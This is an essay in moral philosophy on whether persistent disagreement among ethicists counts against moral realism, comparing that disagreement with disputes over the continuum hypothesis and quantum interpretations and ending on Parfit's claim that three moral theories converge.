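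Sarah McGrath argues that we lack knowledge of a controversial moral claim when the people who deny it are no more likely to be mistaken than we are. Agreement on practical questions weakens arguments like this, because if nine ethicists in ten agree, the dissenters are less of a threat to the majority's claim to knowledge. But a majority is good evidence only if its members reached their views at least partly independently. In these surveys, ethicists were about ten times as likely to be liberal as conservative. If they had all absorbed their opinions from the same political culture, the agreement of 300 ethicists would be little better evidence than the opinion of one.

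The philosopher who ran the surveys answers that ethicists disagree about theory, so they are clearly not just repeating one another. If Kantians, utilitarians and virtue ethicists each apply their own theory and all conclude that capital punishment should be illegal, they have reached the same conclusion by different routes. This would be a good reply if ethicists usually got their practical views from their theories, but the weak correlations between the two in the PhilPapers Survey make that doubtful. An ethicist who opposed the death penalty before studying philosophy could find an argument against it in any of the three theories.

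Another reply is that conservative ethicists often do not hold conservative views. In the first survey, 80% of them favoured background checks for all gun sales, and 55% thought that governments were justified in allowing same-sex marriage. But only 11% thought that first-trimester abortion should generally be legal, compared with 91% of all participants who had an opinion, and only 21% thought physician-assisted death morally permissible. On abortion, at least, ethicists' politics predict their views very well. In the second survey, most of the percentages for conservatives are multiples of 25, which suggests that it included only about four of them, too few to settle the matter.

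The reply shows that politics does not decide everything, and partly independent opinions do seem to count for something. Ethicists' shared politics might also be a result of their moral views as well as a cause, since someone who concludes that capital punishment is wrong has a reason to vote for a party that opposes it. Philosophers in general share this political lean. In the PhilPapers Survey, 53.0% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards socialism and 29.5% towards capitalism.

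### Who answered, and who was never asked

Fewer than a quarter of the philosophers whom Bourget and Chalmers invited completed the PhilPapers Survey. Men were more likely to respond than women, and specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were much more likely to respond than specialists in ethics and related fields. The Views in Bioethics Survey got a better response, with 824 of 1,713 US bioethicists (about 48%) taking part.

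Bourget and Chalmers reweighted the answers to correct for gender and speciality, but this made little difference to the results on normative theory. Support for virtue ethics rose by about two points, while support for consequentialism fell by about one and support for deontology by half a point. They could not correct for differences they had no information about. For instance, philosophers who dislike choosing between labels may have been less willing to take the survey.

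Missing answers could easily change which theory comes first, because the gaps are small, but it would take more to produce a majority. Of the philosophers who took part, 37% endorsed virtue ethics. For half of all those invited to endorse it, about 54% of those who did not take part would have to do so.

The larger omission is of philosophers whom Bourget and Chalmers did not try to reach. Of the 1,785 respondents, 1,004 worked in the United States and 1,430 described themselves as analytic philosophers, the tradition dominant in English-speaking universities. Philosophers based in the US were slightly less likely than others to favour consequentialism (a correlation of −0.13). The survey included no questions from non-Western traditions because Bourget and Chalmers could not find enough that suited multiple choice and that at least half of the philosophers invited would know. A Confucian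 could pick virtue ethics or write in an answer, but no question covered impartial care.

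## What persistent disagreement is evidence of

Philosophers' disagreement over normative theory might show only that the questions are hard. Mackie and Leiter each used disagreement to argue that there are no moral truths. McGrath used it to argue for the weaker claim that many of our moral beliefs are not knowledge.

### Mackie's argument from relativity

Mackie published his argument in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). It runs roughly as follows:

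1. Moral codes differ between societies and periods, and moral beliefs differ between groups within a society.
2. It is easier to explain these differences by supposing that moral codes reflect ways of life than by supposing that they are perceptions, mostly very distorted ones, of objective values.
3. So there are no objective values.

Mackie knew that disagreement alone proves little, because scientists disagree too. But he thought scientists disagree because they speculate from inadequate evidence, whereas people disagree about morality because they live differently.

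The conclusion does not follow from these premises. Folke Tersman points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral disagreement (revised March 2026) that the way-of-life explanation is neutral about whether moral facts exist. People who live monogamously might approve of monogamy out of habit even if monogamy were the right way to live. So Mackie has shown at most that we do not need moral facts to explain moral disagreement. He could add, as Gilbert Harman did, that we should not believe in moral facts unless they help explain something we observe. But that premise would count against moral facts even if everybody agreed about morality, so disagreement would no longer matter much to the argument.

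Enoch (2008) notes in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* that an argument like Mackie's can show at most that our moral opinions do not reflect an independent moral reality. A realist who accepted this would have to admit that we know next to nothing about that reality.

Most realists say that moral truths are accessible, meaning that good inquirers could come to know them. Arguments from disagreement need this premise or one like Wiggins's, because realism alone doesn't imply anything about how much people will agree. But Mackie's evidence comes from whole societies, so a realist can reply that most people have never been in the favourable circumstances that Wiggins's premise requires.

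### Leiter's argument from philosophers

Leiter avoids that reply by looking only at philosophers. In his essay for the National Humanities Center, he argues roughly as follows:

1. Moral philosophers have disagreed about the foundations of ethics for centuries and show no sign of converging.
2. They are about as rational, informed and reflective as inquirers get.
3. If there were moral facts, inquirers like these would have come closer to agreeing about them.
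4. The best explanation of their disagreement is that their theories satisfy their psychological needs, and that no moral facts exist to get in the way.
5. So there are probably no moral facts.

The psychological explanation comes from Friedrich Nietzsche, who thought philosophers start from something they want to be true and find reasons for it afterwards. Because people's needs differ, somebody will be willing to accept the premises of any given theory. Leiter does not say which needs make someone a Kantian or a utilitarian, so this part of the argument is hard to test.

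Even if it is correct, it does not rule out moral facts. One commenter on the essay compares moral disagreement to the dispute over whether lax banking regulation helped cause the financial crisis. Bankers have a strong motive to say that it did not, and clever people can argue either side, but there is still a fact about what happened. Leiter would answer that moral facts, unlike economic ones, do not help explain anything else, which is Harman's premise. Leiter also assumes that moral facts would be accessible when he says that good inquirers would have come closer to agreement.

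Another commenter names one of the conversions that Leiter overlooks, that of Jan Narveson, who was a utilitarian and became a libertarian. The same commenter mentions Thomson, who convinced some philosophers in 2008 when she argued that the bystander must not turn the trolley after all. Her argument may partly explain why support for turning it fell between the two PhilPapers surveys. If so, a good argument did change philosophers' minds, but it moved them away from a consensus.

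### Whether the realist replies apply to philosophers

Many moral disagreements are really about facts. In one of Enoch's examples, societies treat their dead differently because they disagree about what happens after death. He doubts that factual disagreement explains every moral disagreement, since nobody could turn a Nazi into a supporter of human rights just by teaching him that Jews feel pain and humiliation as others do. In a less extreme case, the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett found certain kinds of violence more common among white people in the American South than in the North, and explained this by a Southern culture of honour that permits harsh responses to minor insults. John Doris and colleagues argue that the two groups' disagreement does not seem to depend on ignorance of any fact. Factual disagreement explains even less among philosophers, as their disagreement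 about Transplant shows.

Enoch puts more weight on self-interest. Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that we should give almost all our money to famine relief. If they are right, it is easy to see why nearly everyone disagrees, because agreeing would mean giving up most of what we own or admitting that we are terrible people. Enoch also points out that people's moral views on controversial issues tend to suit their interests. For example, it would be surprising if the American South had condemned slavery while the North defended it.

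Philosophers have possessions of their own, so self-interest could easily distort their views about charity. It does much less to explain why some of them are Kantians and others utilitarians. Utilitarianism demands a lot from people with money, but this should put most professors off to about the same degree, which would produce agreement. Paul Gowder, another commenter on Leiter's essay at the National Humanities Center, suggests a less direct influence. A student's upbringing and interests shape her practical opinions, and she adopts a theory that fits them and defends it for the rest of her career. The weak correlations between philosophers' theories and their verdicts suggest that this is at most part of the explanation. It is also awkward for a realist to accept because, although it leaves room for moral truth, it implies that philosophers use their skills mainly to defend what they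 already believed.

Some realists say that certain moral questions have no determinate answer, much as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Julian Young gives the example of a captain who has a sick man thrown out of a lifeboat to give the other nineteen a chance of rowing to safety. Enoch objects that if the question has no answer, the person who says "permissible" and the person who says "impermissible" are both mistaken, so the realist has two mistakes to explain instead of one. Tersman adds that competent inquirers would probably notice the indeterminacy and stop holding firm opinions.

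Young thinks moral philosophers might not notice that a question is indeterminate because they copied the natural sciences in looking for laws without exceptions, and so felt obliged to give a verdict on every case. Trained philosophers could well make this mistake, perhaps more often than other people. But a realist cannot use this explanation too widely, because if she calls every disputed question indeterminate, she will have few interesting moral truths left.

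Parfit's reply that secular ethics is still young is specifically about philosophers. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that because the field was so young, it was too early to draw anti-realist conclusions from their failure to converge. He compared religion's influence on ethics with its influence on science before the scientific revolution.

This makes present disagreement less surprising, but gives us little reason to expect agreement later. If Parfit was right, agreement should grow as secular work accumulates, yet surveys found no movement towards a single theory between 2009 and 2020. Although he defends realism, Sampson says in *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement* that disagreement seems to have grown since Socrates. However, a young subject might well produce new theories faster than it eliminates old ones. Parfit's claim would be easier to assess if he had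 said roughly how long convergence should take.

Wedgwood's reply is probably the best of these. He rejects the assumption that people who are clever and hard-working enough will always find the truth. Historians know that Julius Caesar was assassinated, but they still argue over whether the English Reformation came mainly from the political elite or from a mass movement. Similarly, it is easy to know that breaking a promise is normally wrong, but much harder to know the ultimate reason why.

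He adds that philosophers may disagree less than they appear to. Someone who gives three theories probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% may spend years defending the first while thinking it more likely false than true. Universities also reward original answers to the hardest questions and cannot penalize wrong ones, so some philosophers become overconfident. These explanations apply to trained philosophers. But on this account, philosophers may be unable to answer the foundational questions of ethics, at least for now, and those are the questions on which Parfit hoped for agreement.

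Enoch thinks a moral realist can treat a disagreement as evidence that somebody has made a mistake, even without identifying the mistake. Suppose Joan and John are equally good at arithmetic, carefully do the same calculation, and get different results. We conclude that one of them made an error, even if we cannot find it, because we already believe that the calculation has only one correct result. This reasoning helps people who are already realists, but Enoch concedes that someone who has no view about realism, and who cannot see that either side has made a mistake, has some reason to doubt realism. Defenders of rival moral theories also lack the record of agreement that careful people normally have in arithmetic.

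### Whether reflective equilibrium would bring agreement

Most moral philosophers use a method called reflective equilibrium, in which they adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit. David Brink argues that not having reflected systematically in this way is a shortcoming, much like lacking evidence. If so, the disagreement between Southerners and Northerners over insults might disappear once they had thought harder about it.

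The method can remove some disagreements, since a person who discovers a conflict among her beliefs has to give something up. But it does not determine what she should give up. Suppose she believes that we should always do whatever has the best outcome, and also that the surgeon must not kill the young man. She can reject the principle or decide that her reaction to the surgeon's case is unreliable. Either choice makes her beliefs consistent, so two people could start with the same conflict, resolve it differently, and never agree.

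In Sampson's account, Justin Horn thinks some disagreements come from different starting intuitions. Some environmentalists believe that trees have value apart from anything they do for sentient beings, and others deny it, yet neither side seems to lack information or reason badly. If there are many disagreements like this, people could use reflective equilibrium perfectly and still end up with many false beliefs. Horn concludes that we could then trust the method only if we had a special reason to think our own intuitions were accurate, and he thinks none of us has one.

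Horn's conclusion would undermine all our moral beliefs, including those that nobody disputes. This seems too strong, because a method can be reliable about some questions but not others, just as a cheap thermometer may be accurate indoors but useless in extreme cold. Reflective equilibrium may be reliable on moral questions about torture but not on those about trees.

Enoch also doubts that the method would end all disagreement, but says that a justified method need not convince everyone, because people can be stupid, closed-minded or biased. That explanation is more plausible for people in general than for two philosophers who have studied each other's arguments for decades. It is hard to settle the matter by observing them because, as Tersman notes, descriptions of the method are too vague for us to tell whether anyone has applied it competently.

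### McGrath's argument and the balance of opinion

McGrath's argument, from 2008, does not assume that moral truths are accessible or that anyone reasons perfectly:

1. You do not know something if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think that she is mistaken than that you are.
2. On contested issues such as capital punishment and eating meat, people like that deny many of our moral beliefs.
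3. So those beliefs are not knowledge.

Realism could be true even if we lack moral knowledge now, and we might still acquire that knowledge later. McGrath's principle is close to conciliationism, the view that you should lose confidence in a belief when your epistemic peers, people as well placed as you to judge it, reject it. Both views need a further premise about who your peers are and how their opinions divide.

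The proportion of dissenters matters because almost every claim has at least one clever opponent. Mackie, for example, rejected even the claim that pain is bad, since he rejected all claims of that kind. If one dissenter were enough to undermine our knowledge of a claim, we would have no moral knowledge. McGrath therefore treats being an outlier as a reason not to count someone as a peer. A conciliationist can likewise consider how many peers are on each side.

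Suppose, for illustration, that ten ethicists judge a yes-or-no question independently and that each has a 60% chance of being right. Each opinion for an answer multiplies the odds that it is right by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4), and each opinion against it divides them by 1.5. If the ethicists split five to five, the odds don't change. If they split nine to one, the majority's lead of eight multiplies the odds by about 26, so an answer that started at even odds is now about 96% likely to be right. The real figure would be lower because ethicists share political views, so their judgments aren't fully independent.

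Mark Boespflug argued in 2025 that moral disagreement is narrower than conciliationist sceptics assume. Eating meat is a good example for McGrath because philosophers are almost evenly split on it, but capital punishment is a poor one, since three-quarters consider it impermissible. Katia Vavova had already argued that conciliationism supports only a very restricted form of moral scepticism. Conciliationism has its greatest effect on normative theories. No more than 37% of philosophers support any one of the three main theories, so whichever you accept, most of your peers disagree with you. You should then be much less confident in your theory, but you need not conclude that all of them are false.

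Richard Rowland uses similar reasoning to reach an anti-realist conclusion. According to Sampson, Rowland argues that a moral truth which no possible agent could discover would make no difference to how anyone should act, and so would not be a moral truth. He thinks perfectly rational and fully informed agents would still disagree about torture, vegetarianism and much else. Because they would know they were equals, they would have to suspend judgment, so even they could not discover these supposed truths. Rowland also needs a premise about what proportion of these agents would disagree, because if 99 in 100 agreed, it is not obvious that the 99 should suspend judgment.

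Conciliationism also applies to itself, since many good epistemologists reject it. David Christensen, one of its defenders, accepts that nobody should be confident in it at present. Adam Elga makes an exception for it because he thinks any coherent method of forming beliefs must recommend itself. Sampson replies that even other conciliationists dispute this defence, so by Elga's own standards he should not rely on it. Conciliationism may still be true, but its supporters should hold any sceptical conclusion they draw from it fairly tentatively.

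### A Bayesian example

Philosophers' disagreement over theory and their agreement on many practical questions seem to support opposite conclusions. Bayes' theorem can be used to combine the two pieces of evidence. All the numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Take the hypothesis that careful reflection reaches moral truth, and start at even odds. Suppose lasting division over theory has probability 0.3 if the hypothesis is true and 0.9 if it is false. The probability of the hypothesis, given the division, is then

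(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25.

Now suppose that, given this division, broad agreement on practical questions has probability 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.5 if it is false. The new probability is

(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.5) ≈ 0.35.

Philosophers' agreement makes up some of the ground but not all of it. The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Inputs | After division over theory | After practical agreement |
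|---|---|---|
| As above | 25% | 35% |
| Division has probability 0.6 if reflection works | 40% | 52% |
| Division has probability 0.1 if reflection works | 10% | 15% |
| Practical agreement equally likely either way | 25% | 25% |
| Starting probability of 80% | 57% | 68% |
| Starting probability of 20% | 8% | 12% |

The figure of 0.3 stands in for the accessibility premise. Someone who thinks philosophers would find moral truths fairly easily if reflection worked should choose a much lower number, and will get a result close to Leiter's. Those who agree with Parfit that ethics is young, or with Wedgwood that its foundations are extremely hard, should choose a higher one, and at 0.6 the two pieces of evidence almost cancel out.

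If ethicists' shared politics would have made them just as likely to agree whether or not reflection works, their agreement is not evidence either way. What we should conclude also depends on how likely we already thought it was that reflection works. This fits Enoch's view that how we should interpret disagreement depends partly on our other reasons for and against realism.

None of these figures is the probability that realism is true, since there could be moral truths that reflection does not reach. If reflection cannot reach moral truths, philosophers would probably disagree about theory whether or not such truths existed, so their disagreement is weak evidence either way.

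## Disagreement in mathematics and physics compared

Mathematicians and physicists also disagree, sometimes for decades, and few people conclude that their subjects contain no facts. In 1989, David Brink pointed out that astronomers had recently disagreed about whether black holes exist, but nobody inferred that there was no fact of the matter. A moral realist can argue that if lasting disagreement among experts does not count against objective truth in mathematics or physics, it should not count against objective truth in ethics either.

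Philosophers call this a "companions in guilt" argument. The reasoning is that if a subject we trust shares a supposed fault of ethics, we must either distrust both subjects or stop treating the feature as a fault. An anti-realist can reply that the two subjects differ in some way that matters, as Mackie did about science, or accept that the other subject also has no objective truths.

The comparison with ethics requires a dispute that has lasted among people who know all the arguments. Mathematicians have such a dispute about infinite sets, and physicists have one about quantum mechanics. Black holes are a less suitable comparison, because astronomers resolved their disagreement about them once they had better observations.

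### The continuum hypothesis

In the 1870s, the German mathematician Georg Cantor discovered that some infinite collections are larger than others. Two collections have the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. By this test there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, since we can pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6, and so on.

The real numbers, which correspond to all the points on a line, cannot be paired off with the whole numbers. Suppose someone claims to have put every real number between 0 and 1 in a numbered list. We can write down a number she has missed. We make its first decimal digit 5, unless the first number on her list has a 5 there, in which case we make it 4. We choose the second digit in the same way from the second digit of the second number, and so on down the list. The result differs from every number on her list in at least one place, so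 there are more real numbers than whole numbers.

Cantor thought that no set of real numbers is larger than the set of integers but smaller than the set of all real numbers. He never proved this claim, known as the continuum hypothesis.

Mathematicians prove theorems from axioms, which are statements they accept without proof. Nearly all ordinary mathematics follows from a standard list of axioms about sets called ZFC. Assuming these axioms don't contradict each other, Kurt Gödel showed in 1938 that nobody can disprove the continuum hypothesis from them, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that nobody can prove it from them either. Roughly speaking, Gödel described a universe of sets in which the axioms and the hypothesis are all true, and Cohen described one in which the axioms are true and the hypothesis is false. Mathematicians therefore can't settle the hypothesis by reasoning more skillfully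 from the standard axioms.

Some set theorists have looked for new axioms that would settle whether the continuum hypothesis is true. One candidate limits sets, roughly, to those we can build up in stages using explicit definitions. It implies that the hypothesis is true, but most set theorists reject it because it rules out too many sets they want to study. Other candidates, called forcing axioms, roughly require the universe of sets to be very rich, and the strongest of them imply that the hypothesis is false. W. Hugh Woodin, a leading set theorist, spent years building a case against the hypothesis and later worked on a programme that would make it true. Joel David Hamkins thinks there are many universes of sets, and that we already largely know how the hypothesis behaves in them.

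Philosophers are divided about whether the continuum hypothesis has a determinate truth value. When Bourget and Chalmers surveyed them, 37.7% accepted or leaned towards the view that it does, 28.7% that it does not, and 33.7% gave some other answer. These figures include only 478 people, and they are philosophers, so the results are weak evidence of what set theorists think. Philosophers were even more divided over the foundations of mathematics. The most popular view, with 21.2%, was structuralism, which is roughly the view that mathematics is about structures and not about particular objects.

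### Proofs, axioms and intuitions

Philosophers have compared ethics with mathematics since Plato, sometimes to defend moral realism and sometimes to attack it. Justin Clarke-Doane (2014), in *Moral Epistemology*, quotes an attack by James Rachels, who pointed out that mathematics has proofs and doubted that we could know moral facts in any similar way.

Clarke-Doane thinks this contrast is misleading. In *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), he argues that our mathematical beliefs have no better claim than our moral beliefs to be self-evident, provable or supported by experience. A proof shows only that a theorem follows from certain axioms, and moral arguments can be just as rigorous. For example, the act utilitarian's argument about the surgeon in Transplant is valid, and a Kantian can accept this while rejecting one of its premises.

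Mathematicians cannot prove their axioms without assuming others, so they often appeal to what seems true. According to *Intuition and Observation*, by Clarke-Doane and Avner Ash, scientists almost all agree about the observations their theories have to explain, but mathematicians openly disagree about the intuitions meant to support their axioms. In this respect mathematics is more like philosophy than like science. For example, the axiom of choice, which is part of ZFC, implies that we could divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each as big as the original. Some mathematicians doubted the axiom because of this result, but most accepted both. A utilitarian does something similar if she accepts that the surgeon should operate rather than give up her theory.

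Mathematics is also indispensable to science, which might seem to give it support that ethics lacks. In *The ethics–mathematics analogy* (2019), Clarke-Doane argues that such differences are either only apparent or matter little. This is plausible for the continuum hypothesis, since no experiment depends on it, but much less so for arithmetic, which engineers rely on constantly. *Morality Is Not Like Mathematics* examines Clarke-Doane's comparison and earlier ones, including John Locke's, and concludes that the differences matter more than the similarities.

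### Why a choice between moralities is different

Clarke-Doane also thinks there is an important difference between the two subjects. Euclid's parallel postulate says that through any point not on a given line there is exactly one line parallel to it. This is true in Euclid's geometry and false in others that mathematicians have studied since the nineteenth century, so mathematicians who work in different geometries are not contradicting each other. Which geometry describes physical space is a separate question, for physicists. Pluralists about mathematics similarly hold that the continuum hypothesis is true of some kinds of set and false of others, and that mathematicians are free to study them all.

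A surgeon who tried to be a pluralist about morality might decide that operating is right according to one set of moral facts and wrong according to another, and that both sets are equally real. She would still have to choose whether to operate. "We have to take a stand", in the words of the book quoted in Sharon Berry's *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*.

Clarke-Doane thinks the problem remains even if there are facts about what we ought to do, all things considered. Suppose the surgeon ought to operate. We can define a slightly different notion, which he writes "ought*", on which she ought* not to operate. She could know both facts and still wonder whether to do what she ought or what she ought*. Telling her that she ought to do what she ought would not help, because she ought* to do what she ought*. He concludes that facts of this kind cannot settle what to do.

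Berry has two objections. The first is that someone who understands the word "ought" cannot sincerely accept that she ought to operate and still regard the decision as open, unless she has weakness of will. If she learns that some alien practice forbids the operation, she might start deliberating again, but she would then be asking whether she really ought to operate. The second objection, which seems right, is that having to choose does not commit us to thinking that one choice is uniquely correct. A country has to decide which side of the road people will drive on, but nobody thinks that the left is objectively correct. On this view, a moral pluralist could act on one of several systems without believing that it is specially correct, although most people would find this hard to accept in a case like the surgeon's.

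If pluralism about sets is correct, mathematicians' disagreement about the continuum hypothesis gives moral realists little help. Realists want an example of experts who persistently disagree about a single fact, and for a pluralist there is no single fact here. Jonas (2019), in *Mathematical and moral disagreement*, argues that the analogy is weaker than it looks because pluralism reconciles mathematical realism with fundamental disagreement in a way that has no good counterpart in ethics. A moral realist can insist that the continuum hypothesis has one true answer, but this is controversial. Anti-realism about mathematics also has able defenders (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), so some moral anti-realists would extend their conclusion to mathematics.

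### Interpretations of quantum mechanics

Physics is a better comparison for ethics than mathematics in this respect, because most people think there is a single physical world to describe. Quantum mechanics represents a particle by its wavefunction, a mathematical expression that physicists use to calculate the probability of each possible measurement result. The wavefunction usually spreads over many positions until physicists measure the particle's position, when they always find it in one place. Physicists disagree about what happens during the measurement.

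According to the Copenhagen interpretation, which most textbooks follow, a particle has no definite position until somebody measures it. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result occurs, each in a different branch of reality. In Bohmian mechanics, the particle had a definite position all along, and a wave guided it there. Under epistemic interpretations, the wavefunction describes somebody's information about the particle rather than the particle itself.

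Elizabeth Gibney (2025), in *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?*, reported a survey by the journal *Nature*, which emailed more than 15,000 researchers and received 1,101 responses. The Copenhagen interpretation was the most popular, with 36%, followed by epistemic interpretations with 17%, many worlds with 15% and Bohmian mechanics with 7%. Only 24% of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct. The rest considered it adequate, merely a useful tool, or merely the best they knew of. Researchers were split 45% to 45% on whether there is a boundary between the quantum world and the ordinary one.

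Earlier polls were much smaller. In *A Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics* (2013), Schlosshauer, Kofler and Zeilinger surveyed 33 people at a 2011 conference in Austria. Norsen and Nelson then gave the same questions to people at a conference in Germany to show how common other views were, and reported the results in *Yet Another Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics* (2013). *Has Anything Changed?* (Jedlička, Kos and colleagues, 2025) reviews these polls and others.

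| Poll | Respondents | Copenhagen | Bohmian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference in Maryland, 1997 | 48 | 27% | 8% |
| Conference in Austria, 2011 | 33 | 42% | 0% |
| Conference in Germany, 2013 | 76 | 4% | 63% |
| Physicists at eight universities, 2016 | 149 | 39% | 2% |
| *Nature*, 2025 | 1,101 | 36% | 7% |

The two conferences in Austria and Germany produced almost opposite results, probably because of who was invited. The larger polls are more informative, although fewer than one in ten of the researchers *Nature* contacted replied. In the 2016 poll, 36% of respondents had no preferred interpretation, so many physicists seem not to have joined the dispute.

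Specialists are no nearer to a consensus. In the *Nature* survey, only 20% of those who had done research in philosophy or quantum foundations chose Copenhagen. The dispute also does not seem to be ending as older physicists retire, since CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) found a range of views at every career stage. In the Austrian poll, one in three participants had never switched interpretations, much like Leiter's lifelong Kantians, and 58% thought personal philosophical prejudice plays a large role in the choice.

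Philosophers are divided about quantum mechanics too. In the PhilPapers Survey, 21.9% favoured hidden-variable theories (which include Bohmian mechanics), 19.4% many worlds, 17.1% theories on which the wavefunction collapses, and 12.8% epistemic interpretations. Most of these respondents are not specialists in physics.

### How much each subject has settled

Physicists are about as divided over interpretation as moral philosophers are over normative theory. But physicists who disagree about many worlds still do the same calculations and, with minor exceptions, predict the same experimental results. This helps to explain why the dispute has lasted, since no observation can favour one interpretation over another if both predict exactly the same observations. Some theories make slightly different predictions, and 58% of the *Nature* respondents thought that experiments would help to decide between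 the viable approaches.

This supports Mackie's claim that scientists disagree for lack of evidence. *Moral Realism and Expert Disagreement* (Singh 2020) describes Thomas Pölzler's more recent version of the argument. Historians may disagree because the sources they need have not survived, and physicists because nobody has built the equipment to test a theory. Neither explanation is a reason to doubt that there are facts about history or physics. Pölzler thinks moral realists have no equally good explanation of moral disagreement.

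Singh answers that moral philosophy is difficult, because its arguments are complicated and its questions are often emotionally charged. He adds that if ethics differs from physics in some other way, that difference is the real objection to moral realism, and anti-realists should stop citing disagreement. But what a disagreement shows often depends on what else we know. If two witnesses disagree about the colour of a car, this is unsurprising if they saw it at night and puzzling if they saw it at noon. Someone who takes the lighting into account is still using their disagreement as evidence. Pölzler can similarly say that disagreement counts against realism only where we cannot find a good realist explanation for it.

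Mathematicians agree about what follows from given axioms, and moral philosophers mostly agree about what follows from given theories. But this kind of agreement is easy to reach. Astrologers could agree perfectly about what their rules imply for someone born in March even if the rules were worthless. Mathematicians' agreement about prime numbers is more impressive, because almost all of them accept outright that there are infinitely many, whatever they think about the continuum hypothesis.

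Ethics has a settled core too. Nearly all ethicists think that pain is bad and that parents have a responsibility to look after their children, and large majorities agree on many applied questions. But disputes in ethics affect ordinary life more than disputes in mathematics and physics do. An engineer can design a computer chip without deciding whether the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, or build a bridge without knowing whether the continuum hypothesis is. People decide several times a day whether to eat meat, and philosophers are almost evenly divided on whether doing so is permissible.

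The settled part of physics has also passed tests it could have failed, because an experiment can contradict what every physicist expected, whichever interpretation they prefer. It is hard to think of a similar test that could show ethicists to be wrong about a verdict they all accept. This makes it more likely that some of their agreement comes from a shared culture. The comparison with physics supports Wedgwood's view that people can know a lot about a subject while its foundations remain in dispute, but it doesn't show that ethicists have such knowledge.

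### Whether the argument undermines itself

Another objection is that philosophers disagree about nearly everything, including whether moral realism is true. Singh notes that in the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, only 14 of the 30 questions had an answer that at least half of respondents favoured. If disagreement shows that ethics has no objective truths, it seems to show the same about most of philosophy. This is an overgeneralization objection, and Singh turns it against the anti-realist directly:

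1. If experts have disagreed widely and for a long time about which theory of a subject is correct, we can infer that the subject has no objective facts.
2. Experts have disagreed in this way about whether moral anti-realism is true.
3. So there is no objective fact about whether moral anti-realism is true.

An anti-realist who accepts the first premise therefore cannot claim that her view is objectively true. The second premise is clearly correct. When Bourget and Chalmers gave philosophers more specific options, 31.6% favoured the realist view that moral facts are natural facts, 26.6% favoured the realist view that they are not, and 20.8% favoured constructivism. Mackie's view that all moral claims are false got 5.3%.

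Pölzler replies that biases and rationalization might explain why philosophers have not recognized that anti-realism is true. As Singh says, a realist can give the same explanation for why anti-realists have not recognized that realism is true. An anti-realist could instead accept that philosophy does not aim at truth and is more like an art, but this is a philosophical claim that she presumably thinks is true.

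Singh's argument works well against someone who thinks that disagreement proves anti-realism, but it does not make realism any more likely. Its conclusion is that there is no objective fact about which view is correct, which would be as bad for realism as for anti-realism. Most anti-realists can also avoid the argument by claiming only that disagreement is some evidence against objective facts. Disagreement about anti-realism should then make them less confident in it, but they can still think it is probably true.

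Singh also argues that disagreement has no evidential value. Hanno Sauer had claimed that moral agreement supports anti-realism, because objective truths are usually hard to discover and we should not expect people to agree about them easily. By the same reasoning, Singh says, disagreement among moral philosophers would support realism. Leiter thinks it supports anti-realism, and since it cannot support both, Singh concludes that it supports neither. This does not follow, because lasting disagreement lacks evidential value only if it is equally likely whether or not realism is true. The conflict between Sauer's reasoning and Leiter's does not show that, since one of them may be wrong.

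His remaining argument concerns the phrase "best explanation". An anti-realist who says that her view best explains moral disagreement seems to accept at least one objective fact about which explanations people should prefer. This fact is about what to believe, not how to act, but Terence Cuneo and others have argued that if there are no objective moral reasons, there are no objective reasons for belief either. In that case, nobody has an objective reason to believe anti-realism. This is also a companions in guilt argument, with reasons for belief taking the place of physics.

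Christopher Cowie rejects the analogy. He thinks claims about reasons for belief can be understood as claims about what the evidence supports, and that these are not normative in the way moral claims are. A barometer reading can make rain likely whether or not anybody ought to care about the weather. Someone who denies that there are moral facts can still accept that some evidence supports some conclusions, and she needs nothing more to argue for her view. Singh replies that moral disagreement does not establish this difference between evidence and morality. Singh is right, but an anti-realist can defend the difference on other grounds.

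Cowie's objection is about reasons for belief, but it also suggests a difficulty for the comparison with physics. We trust physicists despite their disagreement over interpretation because their predictions keep coming true. If moral philosophers had a similar record, a realist could cite it without mentioning physics. Without one, our reason for trusting physicists does not apply to moral philosophers.

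## Parfit's argument that three theories agree

A realist could answer the argument from disagreement by showing that moral philosophers disagree less than they seem to. Parfit attempted this in *On What Matters* (2011). He revised Kant's test for wrong acts wherever he found a counterexample, and argued that the revised test selects the same principles as rule consequentialism and Scanlon's contractualism. He compared the defenders of the three theories to people climbing the same mountain from different sides.

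### Repairing Kant's test

Parfit (2002) made most of the repairs in a series of lectures, *What We Could Rationally Will*. Kant judged acts by their maxims, roughly the policies or aims behind them. On one version of his test, a maxim is forbidden if nobody could succeed in acting on it once everybody accepted it or thought it permissible. Kant's best example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he won't. If everyone thought such promises were permissible, nobody would believe them and he would not get his loan.

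Parfit objects that this version misses most serious wrongs. If everyone killed or lied whenever it benefited them, some killings and lies would still succeed. Lies could still work because even selfish people usually gain by telling the truth, so most statements would still be true. By this test, some good acts would also be wrong. Parfit imagines a German civilian during the Second World War who lies to the police to help Jews escape. If everybody had thought such lies permissible, the police might have believed no one and the lie could not have worked, but that is no reason to think it wrong.

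Under Kant's better-known Formula of Universal Law, we may act on a maxim only if we could rationally will that everyone act on it. This rules out selfish killing and lying because most of us would lose more from other people's killing and lying than we would gain from our own. The formula also works well for overfishing and pollution, where each person does almost no harm but together they do a lot. Parfit still found counterexamples, and each led him to change the formula.

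Some people have no children so that they can spend more time working for the future of humanity. They could not will that everyone do the same, since humanity would then have no future, but they are doing nothing wrong. Parfit therefore considered a version in which we test an act by whether we could rationally will that everyone *believe* such acts are permissible. As Chappell explains, this version can handle acts that are harmless as long as enough people choose differently. We can let everyone feel free to leave farming because some people will want to stay.

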